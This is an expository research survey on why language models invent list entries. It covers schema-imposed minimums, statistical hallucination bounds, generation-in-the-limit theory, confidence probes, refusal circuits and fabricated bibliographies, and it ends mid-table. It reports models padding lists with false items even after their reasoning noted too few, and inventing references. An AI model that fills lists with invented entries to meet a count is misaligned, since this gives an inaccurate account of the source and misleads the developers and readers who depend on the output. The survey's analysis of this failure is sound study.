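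A requested number may affect a model differently when it lists items from memory, for two reasons. First, the model has no text to copy fillers from. A model with an email in front of it can copy the sign-off, but a model listing Jacques Tati's films has to pad with closely related films or invented titles. Second, a shortage is harder to notice. A model can search an email to the end, as Qwen apparently did in its reasoning, but a model that has recalled five Tati films can't search its parameters in the same way, so it may also treat a request for ten as evidence that at least ten exist. The false counts of grammatical errors suggest that models rely on such evidence even when they could check it against the text. A requested number might therefore do more harm in recall than in extraction, but testing this requires varying the number while keeping the true set fixed.

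### Obedience or error

A model that returns three entries when the schema sets a minimum of three has arguably done what the developer wanted. Developers use schemas because other software reads the output and may fail if the format is wrong. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* promises replies that always follow the supplied schema, so that nobody has to check or retry them. On this view, a list with one entry is a failure, and whoever set the minimum is to blame for any invented entries. Some of the results fit this view, because the models behaved as if they were following an instruction. Most shortened their lists when the prompt said that fewer items were fine, and a minimum had no effect when the text had enough items.

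Published rules for resolving conflicts between instructions don't resolve this one. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, tells them to follow all applicable instructions unless one conflicts with an instruction of higher authority. A developer's instruction, for example, outranks a user's. But Barali and Paudel put the instruction and the schema in the same user message, so neither outranked the other. Even when a schema does have higher authority, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* tells the model to respect both its letter and its spirit. Read literally, the minimum requires three entries, but its purpose is presumably to get three requests, which the email doesn't contain.

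Padding can be called an error partly because of its consequences. As Barali and Paudel argue, a short list is still correct data, and a placeholder shows that something is missing. A padded list passes every format check but is wrong. A developer will notice a program that stops because a list is too short, but may never notice that "Thanks, Alan" has entered a database of requests.

Padding is also not fully obedient, because it meets the minimum by breaking another part of the schema. The schema in the experiment described what counted as an item, such as something the sender asks the recipient to do, and an entry added only to reach the minimum doesn't fit that description. The model could have met the minimum without a false entry by writing "N/A" twice. When the model was shown a minimum, only 5.6% of the outputs indicated a shortage without over-counting (a lower limit, since the scoring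 missed some notes). Even when the prompt explicitly permitted "N/A", so that an honest entry would have satisfied every instruction, half the lists still contained padding.

Obedience therefore explains the longer lists better than it explains what models put in them. The main measurement, the change in length, is the same whether one calls it compliance or failure.

### What an honest short list looks like

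What a model should say about a short list depends on why it is short. A model that recalls all six of Tati's features can add that there are no others, but one that recalls only five should say that there may be more. If it said that Tati made only five features, it would avoid padding the list but still make a false claim.

When a form requires at least three requests and the email contains only one, every option has a drawback. Listing the one request is accurate but breaks the minimum. Adding "N/A" twice satisfies the minimum, but a program that counts entries will report three requests unless its developer has told it to skip placeholders. A refusal leaves out the one real request, and the program can't read a refusal written in prose. Usman calls this drawback the refusal tax, and found that GPT-5.5 with a form that offered a way out was the only combination of model and form with no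 inventions and no broken forms.

On the support tickets, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in valid JSON of its own design, giving the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software can parse such a reply but must be written to handle it. When a list can only be partly filled, the reply would work better if it also included the true entries.

When a prompt asks for all the requests in an email and there is only one, the model can list it without comment. But if the prompt asks for three, a reader who gets one without comment can't tell whether the email contained no more or the model stopped too soon. In Barali and Paudel's test, 28.5% of the outputs were short lists without comment when the model was shown a minimum. A reader would have to compare those lists with the source text to find out which contained all the true items.

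## Why pretraining makes invented members look likely

In the calculation with Jacques Tati's films, an invented Hulot title scored lower than the real films but was still a serious candidate. A statistical argument explains why pretraining should give such titles some probability, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) begin *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* by distinguishing predicting text from stating facts. If someone types "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna" on a phone, "sandwich" and "salad" are good suggestions for the next word. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write its own sentences about who ate what and where, most of them will be false. Pretraining optimises a model for prediction, and developers then use it to generate text.

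### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a corpus mentions many research papers. The missing mass is the chance that the next mention, in new text from the same source, will be of a paper that the corpus doesn't contain. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, needs only a count:

missing mass ≈ papers mentioned exactly once / total number of mentions

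The share of mentions that are a paper's only mention in the corpus estimates how often a new mention introduces a new paper. Researchers call this share the monofact rate or singleton rate. The estimate works because each mention can be treated as new and compared with the rest of the corpus, where its paper is missing only if it was mentioned once.

If the estimate is 20%, a model that predicts the text well has to assign about 20% of its probability to papers that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the real ones from plausible false references, which vastly outnumber them, so almost all of that probability goes to papers that don't exist.

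Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

false share ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The false share is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false, and the one-off share is the Good-Turing estimate. The third term is small if false statements greatly outnumber facts (by a factor of at least eˢ), and the last term allows for sampling error in n training documents.

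Take all the statements to which a model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if that probability equals their average frequency in the kind of text it learned from, and miscalibrated otherwise. Calibration usually means something different, that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### A worked example

The bound uses the share of mentions, not of papers, so if 20% of the papers in a field appear only once in the corpus, it doesn't follow that at least 20% of generated references will be false. The table assumes perfect calibration, a million plausible false references for every real one, and a δ of 1%.

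| Papers in the corpus | Total mentions | One-off share of mentions | Minimum share of false references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 mentioned once, 80,000 mentioned ten times | 820,000 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 20,000 mentioned once, 40,000 mentioned twice | 100,000 | 20% | 18% |

In the first corpus, 20% of the papers appear once, but the bound guarantees only that at least 1.7% of references are false. In the second corpus, papers that appear once make up 20% of mentions, and the guaranteed minimum is 18%. For a narrow topic with only 1,000 mentions, the allowance for sampling error would be 19.6 percentage points, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing, although the reasoning behind it still applies.

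The bound applies to single statements. In a list, the risk of an invented entry grows as the model uses up the members it knows, as in the Tati calculation. For example, a model might put 10% of its probability on each of eight papers it has learned and the other 20% on invented ones. If it never repeats a paper, the chance that its next entry is invented rises from 20% at the start to 50% after six true entries.

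### Assumptions and a test

The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these conditions make the task easier than it is in practice, so real models could do worse. The proof also assumes regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption can make the task harder than it is in practice, because patterns in the data can help a real model find true statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average, which multiplies the third term by r.

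The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example, because a model can learn it only from text that states it.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that models invent references because real ones appear only once in the training data. Authors and institutions publicise their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few papers should appear only once, apart from very recent ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles.

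Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts and false output with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each naming an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed false output to stay far below the one-off share without breaking the bound.

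Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an old and very small language model, on biographies, and repeated 5% of them ten times late in the process. False output fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model concentrated on facts it had learned well. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition cut it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often, which could lead it to leave other true members out of a list.

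### From generating answers to judging them

The bound covers only one kind of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other errors, to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It shows that generating valid answers is at least as hard, in a certain sense, as judging whether a given answer is valid.

Their judging task, "Is-It-Valid", mixes equal numbers of valid answers from the training distribution and plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Without prompts, the result is:

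err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of the judging task that it gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible errors.
- δ is no longer a failure probability. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all answers above the threshold and the probability of those answers in the training distribution.

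If the model misjudges 10% of the answers, |V|/|E| is 1% and δ is 2%, at least 17% of its output is wrong.

The factor of two arises in both ways of misjudging. If the model accepts a false answer, it generates that answer with probability above 1/|E|, while the answer appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|). Now suppose the valid answers that the model wrongly rejects make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the judging task. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to answers below the threshold. Few of these are valid and each gets very little probability, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 20% goes to errors.

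Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the answers above the threshold too much or too little total probability, training loss would fall if all their probabilities were multiplied by the same suitable factor and the rest were rescaled. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn to make it.

### Rules, repetition and rare members

The accuracy of a list depends on whether the model can distinguish true members from plausible false ones, which it can do by learning a rule or by seeing the members often enough.

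| List requested | What the training text offers | Does the argument predict false entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years since 1980 | a simple rule | no, if the model has learned the rule |
| US states | no rule, but constant repetition | no |
| Papers by a minor author | no rule and few mentions | yes, for papers the model has not learned |

Nothing about the name "Ohio" shows that it is a US state, but models can learn the states because texts repeat them so often. The same is true of national capitals, which Kalai and colleagues say models rarely get wrong. Texts mention a person's less famous work less often. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

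A model can also fail because it represents a subject badly. The researchers give the example of letter counting, which is hard for the same reason as the letter conditions in Ravichander and colleagues' test.

In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also attribute invented references to poor representation. As in the 2023 paper, they expect few references to appear only once in the training data, and they describe a neural network as less reliable than a database of titles. Facts that appear only once could still matter for a list, because a paper may be mentioned in many places but linked to the list's topic in only one.

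The theorem applies awkwardly to whole lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any open-ended answer with at least one falsehood as an error, so a list with one invented paper counts the same as a list with ten. The bound therefore limits how often lists can be fully correct, but not how much padding they contain. Leaving out members doesn't count as an error either, since a short list of true members can be valid.

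A closer parallel is the treatment of "I don't know" in the supplement to the 2026 paper. The supplement describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On questions whose answers it has not seen, it declines as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can't be much higher. The model's rate of declining depends on how often writers decline, not on what it knows itself. Similarly, a model that learns list lengths from better-informed writers matches their lengths regardless of how many members it knows.

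### Valid new strings, but not all of them

A separate theory makes no assumptions about probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly chooses a language, here meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates that may also be infinite. It reveals the language's strings one at a time and eventually shows them all. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from the language that the adversary has not yet shown, and it gets no feedback. The algorithm succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

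Mark Gold showed in 1967 that an algorithm can't always identify the chosen language, even in the limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can always learn to generate from that language. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 4 and of 8, and the adversary has shown 8, 16 and 24. All four candidates remain possible, but they all contain every multiple of 8, so an algorithm that writes only further multiples of 8, such as 32, can't make a mistake. If the chosen language is all the even numbers, though, the algorithm will miss most of them until the adversary reveals a number such as 10.

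The general algorithm keeps the candidate languages that are consistent with everything shown so far. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, it arranges some of them in a chain, each containing the next, and generates from the last one it has reached. Early on, it may generate strings outside the true language, which resembles hallucination. The true language eventually joins the chain permanently, and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output is then valid. But these subsets can keep shrinking, so the algorithm may later generate only a narrow part of the true language. This resembles mode collapse, when a generative model keeps producing a small range of outputs.

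*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines whether an algorithm can avoid both problems. Its strict standard for breadth requires the algorithm to be able to produce every unseen member. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) summarise later results in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*. Full coverage is as hard as identifying the language, so for many collections it is impossible without errors. But Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that an algorithm can always cover at least half the language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings, and still stop making mistakes. If the adversary reveals only a share α of the language, the guarantee falls to α/2.

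### Trading precision for recall

Strauss and colleagues restate the conflict as one between precision and recall. For finite sets, their definitions match the ones for the Tati list. For infinite sets, they measure both on larger and larger finite portions. An algorithm that makes a mistake at entries 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has made 10 mistakes after 1,024 entries and 20 after about a million. Its precision approaches 1 even though it never stops making mistakes.

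Allowing such increasingly rare errors can greatly improve recall. When the adversary reveals almost nothing, the guaranteed coverage approaches zero for an algorithm that must eventually stop making mistakes, but approaches 100% for the paper's more permissive algorithm. This formalizes the choice between under-listing and padding, because an algorithm that never risks a false entry may leave out most of the true ones.

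Making more errors does not always increase recall. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) found collections of languages for which a higher error rate gives no extra breadth.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require every language to be infinite because an algorithm that must keep producing new strings would eventually run out of members in a finite one. A model writing a factual list can run out in the same way, as when it has listed all six Tati films and starts a seventh entry. The theory excludes this case by definition, and the game has no equivalent of ending a list.

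The second difference is that the game requires new strings, while a model listing Tati's films should repeat what its training text contains. Strauss and colleagues show that if the adversary reveals the whole language, an algorithm that may repeat known strings in even a small fixed share of its output can reach full precision and full recall. If the adversary reveals only a share α of the language, the guaranteed recall without lasting errors is α. For factual lists, this suggests that the conflict mainly concerns members that a model never saw or can't recall. The analogy is still loose, because the algorithm can test any string against each candidate language, while a language model has no list of possible filmographies to check.

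The adversary's examples do resemble ordinary text in one way, since the adversary gives only true members, and ordinary text about Tati far more often names films he made than films he did not make.

### Why the bounds do not make padding inevitable

The calibration bounds apply to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but its use would be limited. Later training can also move a model away from the probabilities of its training text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, although that test measured the usual kind of calibration rather than the kind used in the theorem. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after later training partly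 to exam-style grading.

A model can give up calibration in the theorem's sense without its confidence becoming less reliable. Suppose a model recalls five Tati films and assigns an item probability of 5% to its best guess for a sixth. It could list only those five and say that the list may be incomplete. Its lists would then be shorter than those in its training text, which is miscalibration in the theorem's sense, but its 5% estimate could still be accurate.

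Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether giving up calibration is enough. Using the framework of Kalai and Vempala, they consider any model that produces statements absent from its training data. If U is the set of unseen statements and K is the largest possible number of facts, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

false share ≥ share of unseen statements × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Suppose that 10% of a model's output is new, that K/|U| is one in a million and that δ, again the chance that the bound fails, is 1%. Then at least 9.999% of all its output is false, which is nearly everything new. Spreading probability over many unseen statements doesn't help, because so few are true. Neither does concentrating it on one, because the training data doesn't indicate which are true. In this framework, only a model that never produces statements outside its training data can avoid false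 statements altogether.

That restriction would severely limit a model meant to write new sentences or solve new problems, but it would matter less for a model listing films, since the true titles are usually somewhere in its training text. The result also depends on regularity, which leaves a model with no information about which unseen statements are true. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on the model's answers could provide some of this information.

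A document in the prompt also supplies such information. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a source it can check. Their bound therefore can't explain why the models in Barali and Paudel's experiment padded their lists of the requests in an email. It may help explain why a model listing papers from memory can readily produce invented titles.

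## Whether a model can tell its invented members from its real ones

A model that gives an invented Hulot film a high probability may still have information that marks the film as doubtful. If so, better training or prompting could get it to leave the title out; otherwise, only better recall or an outside source can help. The evidence suggests that models usually have this information, though it is imperfect, and that they use it less than they could.

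### Confidence in a single entry

If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 film titles, about 70 of them should belong on the list. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts entries into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of entries in bin b and n is the total. Another measure, the AUC (area under the curve), depends only on how confidence ranks the entries. It is the chance that a random true entry has higher confidence than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

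Suppose three models write the same ten entries, five of them true.

| Confidence in each true entry | Confidence in each false entry | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 1 |

For preventing padding, calibration matters less than whether the model gives real entries higher confidence than invented ones, provided the cut-off falls between the two. If half the entries on a list are real, a model that is 50% confident in every entry is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it decide which ones to drop. A model that gives invented entries 75% confidence is badly overconfident, yet a cut-off at 85% would remove all of them and keep any real entries that scored higher.

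Researchers measure a model's confidence in four main ways. The easiest measure to obtain is token probability, which the model already computes, but it reflects how likely the words are at that point in the text. In the earlier calculation with Jacques Tati's films, the false neighbours went from improbable to almost certain once the known films were on the list, although the model had received no new information about them.

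Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 measures on 12,000 questions. On questions with one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B stated an average confidence of 94.8% but got 48.0% right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

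The third measure is agreement between repeated samples. It works when a question has one right answer, but less well when there are several. A model asked for a headache drug may name acetaminophen in some samples and ibuprofen in others, which looks like doubt even though both answers are right. Wang and colleagues asked models for one answer to questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama's accuracy rose to 61.7% while its agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The drop was nearly three times as large as in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model knows more of the right answers. Most lists have several members, so agreement is more informative when the question is about a single entry.

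The last method trains a probe on the model's internal activations. It requires access to the model and a set of entries already labelled true or false.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measures calibration item by item in lists with known answers, such as all the colours mentioned in a short text. Perplexity, a measure based on token probability, gave the best calibration. But the text was in the model's prompt, and token probability may be less reliable when a model lists members from memory and has no real ones left.

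### Asking a model about its own references

The best-known test of whether models can recognise their own inventions is in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and their judgements matched the search results on at least 99. The invented share ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B.

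The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without any outside source:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference exists. The score was the share of "yes" answers in ten samples. One of three wordings also showed the model other references for comparison.
- **Indirect questions** asked who wrote it, three times in separate sessions. The same model then estimated how much the lists of authors overlapped, and the score was the average overlap.

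Training text about a real paper usually gives its authors alongside the title, so a model that has learned the paper should name the same people each time it is asked. An invented title has no authors to recall, so the model may name a different plausible set each time. In the researchers' illustration, a model confirms twice that a survey of communication complexity exists, but names different authors when asked who wrote it.

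For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.887 with the plainest direct question and 0.878 with the indirect one. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and averaging the scores from both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smallest Llama models.

A model can also name the same authors every time for an invented title. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. This is a serious weakness for lists, because padded entries tend to resemble real ones. Asked who directed *Monsieur Hulot à la gare*, a model would probably answer "Jacques Tati" every time, so a useful question would have to be about something the title doesn't reveal, such as the rest of the cast. The method can also reject a real paper whose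 authors the model never learned.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the fault may lie more in how models generate text than in what they have learned, since the checks use the same parameters that produced the false titles. The indirect questions don't fully support this conclusion, because comparing three independent answers brings together information that the model doesn't have when it writes a title once. The direct questions are better evidence, because the share of "yes" answers approximates a probability that the model computes in a single pass, although the title is already in the prompt by then.

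Newer work also finds that generating an answer and checking it can give different results. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) compared ten candidate answers for each of 1,000 questions. For only 592 questions, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true.

### Names that a model recognises

Some of this information is visible inside models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied two small Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector into a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

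Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, the leading feature for known names responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the leading feature for unknown names responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". An invented Hulot title resembles the real ones in the same way.

The features also affect whether a model refuses to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Both effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so pretraining seems to create them and later tuning seems to connect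 them to refusal.

The signal appears at the last token of a name. If a user asks about a film, the title is already in the question, so the model can react to the signal before it answers. But the model writes the titles in a list itself, and the signal may come only when a title is complete. The model can't delete the title at that point, though it can still add a warning or end the list.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

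In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how refusal works in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model with more interpretable parts, used it to find the features behind the first word of an answer, and then changed those features in the original model.

A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, and when asked which sport he plays, the model apologises and replies that it has no record of him. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

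The same circuit can fail when a model has learned a name but not the answer. Asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

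This account is partial. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features' activity by far more than it normally varies. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

The circuit suggests a hypothesis about padding that these experiments did not test. On this account, Tati's familiar name switches off the refusal before the first entry, and the model lists the five films it recalls. His name remains just as familiar after the fifth film, so the refusal stays off even though the model can recall no more. The refusal would therefore depend on whether the subject is familiar, not on whether the model can recall another member.

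If so, padding should be worst for subjects of middling fame, because the model would refuse to answer about an unknown name and might recall enough real members for a very famous one. Researchers could test this by recording the "can't answer" features after each entry, or by suppressing the known-name features after the last recalled film to see whether the end token becomes more likely. Suppression may not have this effect, because the circuit controls the choice between an apology and an answer at the start of a reply, whereas the choice after the fifth film is between a line break and the end token.

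### Probes for invented entities

A probe can look for signs of invention as the text appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long, detailed answers, including some with references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from the model's internal vector h at each token:

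p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and an entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. For Llama 3.3 70B, they compared both versions with perplexity and with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled continuations vary.

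| Method | AUC, long answers | Invented entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Long answers are harder than trivia for every method. Based on its rates, the best probe would flag on average 1.4 of the two invented references in a bibliography of 40, and 3.8 of the 38 real ones. The labels also contain errors, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

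The probes are designed to detect invented entities, so they may miss real ones that don't belong in the list. *Soigne ton gauche*, for example, is a real film, and the error is in its stated relation to Tati. Obeso and colleagues call such relational errors the main limitation of their approach.

A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by other models, with an AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. So the signal can't come only from the writing model's own guesswork. It may reflect knowledge that the models share, or features common to invented names. Either would be useful for catching padding, but the result weakens the claim that a model is aware of inventing something as it writes.

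Evaluations can also make detectors look better than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored several detectors previously evaluated by word overlap with a reference answer. With a language model as judge instead, the AUC of perplexity for Mistral 7B on one question set fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some complex detectors. Invented members tend to come late in a list, so a probe could score well partly by learning position.

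In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by feeding each generated reference back into the model on its own. They trained separate probes to detect wrong titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (digital identifiers) in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On new topics, the probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. But a probe trained on one field performed close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59), so this model seems to have no single signal that a reference is invented. Probes transferred better between fields in Mistral Small 24B.

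Chen and colleagues also altered the neurons most closely associated with wrong titles. Amplifying 224 of them fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, but it ruined the other fields too, which suggests that it damaged the model generally. Switching them off raised the share to 82.8%, a gain of only six or seven titles, since each test had about 100 references. Switching off the neurons associated with wrong years or wrong venues lowered accuracy in those fields. The probes' evidence for a signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that switching off neurons reduces errors.

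### What later training does to confidence

Base models' confidence in their short answers matches how often they are right surprisingly well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 tests, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, whatever their size.

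Their explanation, like the argument of Kalai and colleagues, is that pretraining corrects probabilities that are too high or too low if the model can easily learn the correction. For the correction to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. For lists, this implies that some information about confidence exists before an answer begins, not only after a title is complete.

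Preference training can make a model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, was clearly overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers also worsens overconfidence.

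Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct by rescaling every score, but rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so a worse ranking is harder to repair. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that AUC, a measure of that ranking, fell steadily as accuracy rose during training with GRPO. If the same happened with factual lists, a model could recall more members but become worse at telling which of its entries are doubtful.

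Preference training can also improve calibration instead of damaging it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does this with pairs in which the confidence attached to each claim has been corrected. A reward for a whole answer gives a much weaker signal, because two answers also differ in what they claim, and those differences obscure the differences in calibration.

### Whether models act on their confidence

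The strongest evidence that models use their confidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of whether it would decline in the second. The model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

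The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by adding an internal direction that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Most of the effect came from shifts in the model's confidence rather than in how much confidence it required before answering. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of the time.

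GPT-4o used the signal inefficiently. Without the option to decline, it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With the option, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. The option cut its right answers by 53% and its wrong ones by 63%, so accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Yet its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90 on similar questions. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions, but choosing the ones it was most confident about, would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may explain part of the shortfall, since it included a warning that some questions might have no right answer.

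Other results suggest that whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" on some questions, then answered about 66% of them correctly when that option was removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Offering an "Unknown" option can therefore suppress answers that a model could have given. Similarly, models in Barali and Paudel's email task left out more true items when the prompt included the "fewer is fine" line.

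A model may also be too lenient towards entries it has already written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assigned up to 60% confidence to some wrong answers when these appeared as their own, but close to zero when they appeared as the user's. Every earlier entry in a list is the model's own, so a check in the same conversation may pass titles that a separate session would reject.

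A model sometimes pads a list even after writing in its reasoning that there are too few items, as Qwen3.5-9B did with the requests in an email. A multiple-choice test shows declining as an option, but to stop after the fifth Tati film, the model would have to choose the end token over another line break or add that it can recall no more. A learned list length and a request for ten titles both make the line break more likely, so even a reliable signal of doubt may not end the list.

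## Bibliographies: the best-measured case

Researchers have measured invented entries more thoroughly in bibliographies than in any other kind of list. Software can check whether millions of references match published works by looking them up in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Bibliographies also show how invented entries spread in ordinary use, because people copy references from language models into papers and court filings that anyone can check later.

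### A list made of smaller lists

Each reference is itself a short list of fields, such as the title, authors, journal, year and DOI. A model can fill each field plausibly without knowing the paper, since a title about bridges suggests an engineering journal and almost any recent year will do. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes inventing a whole paper from citing a real one with corrupted details, such as the wrong authors. A reader can usually still find the real paper, but will waste time searching for an invented one.

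The author field is especially revealing because it is a closed list. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them, without saying how many authors each paper had.

| True number of authors | Names per answer | False names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 8% |
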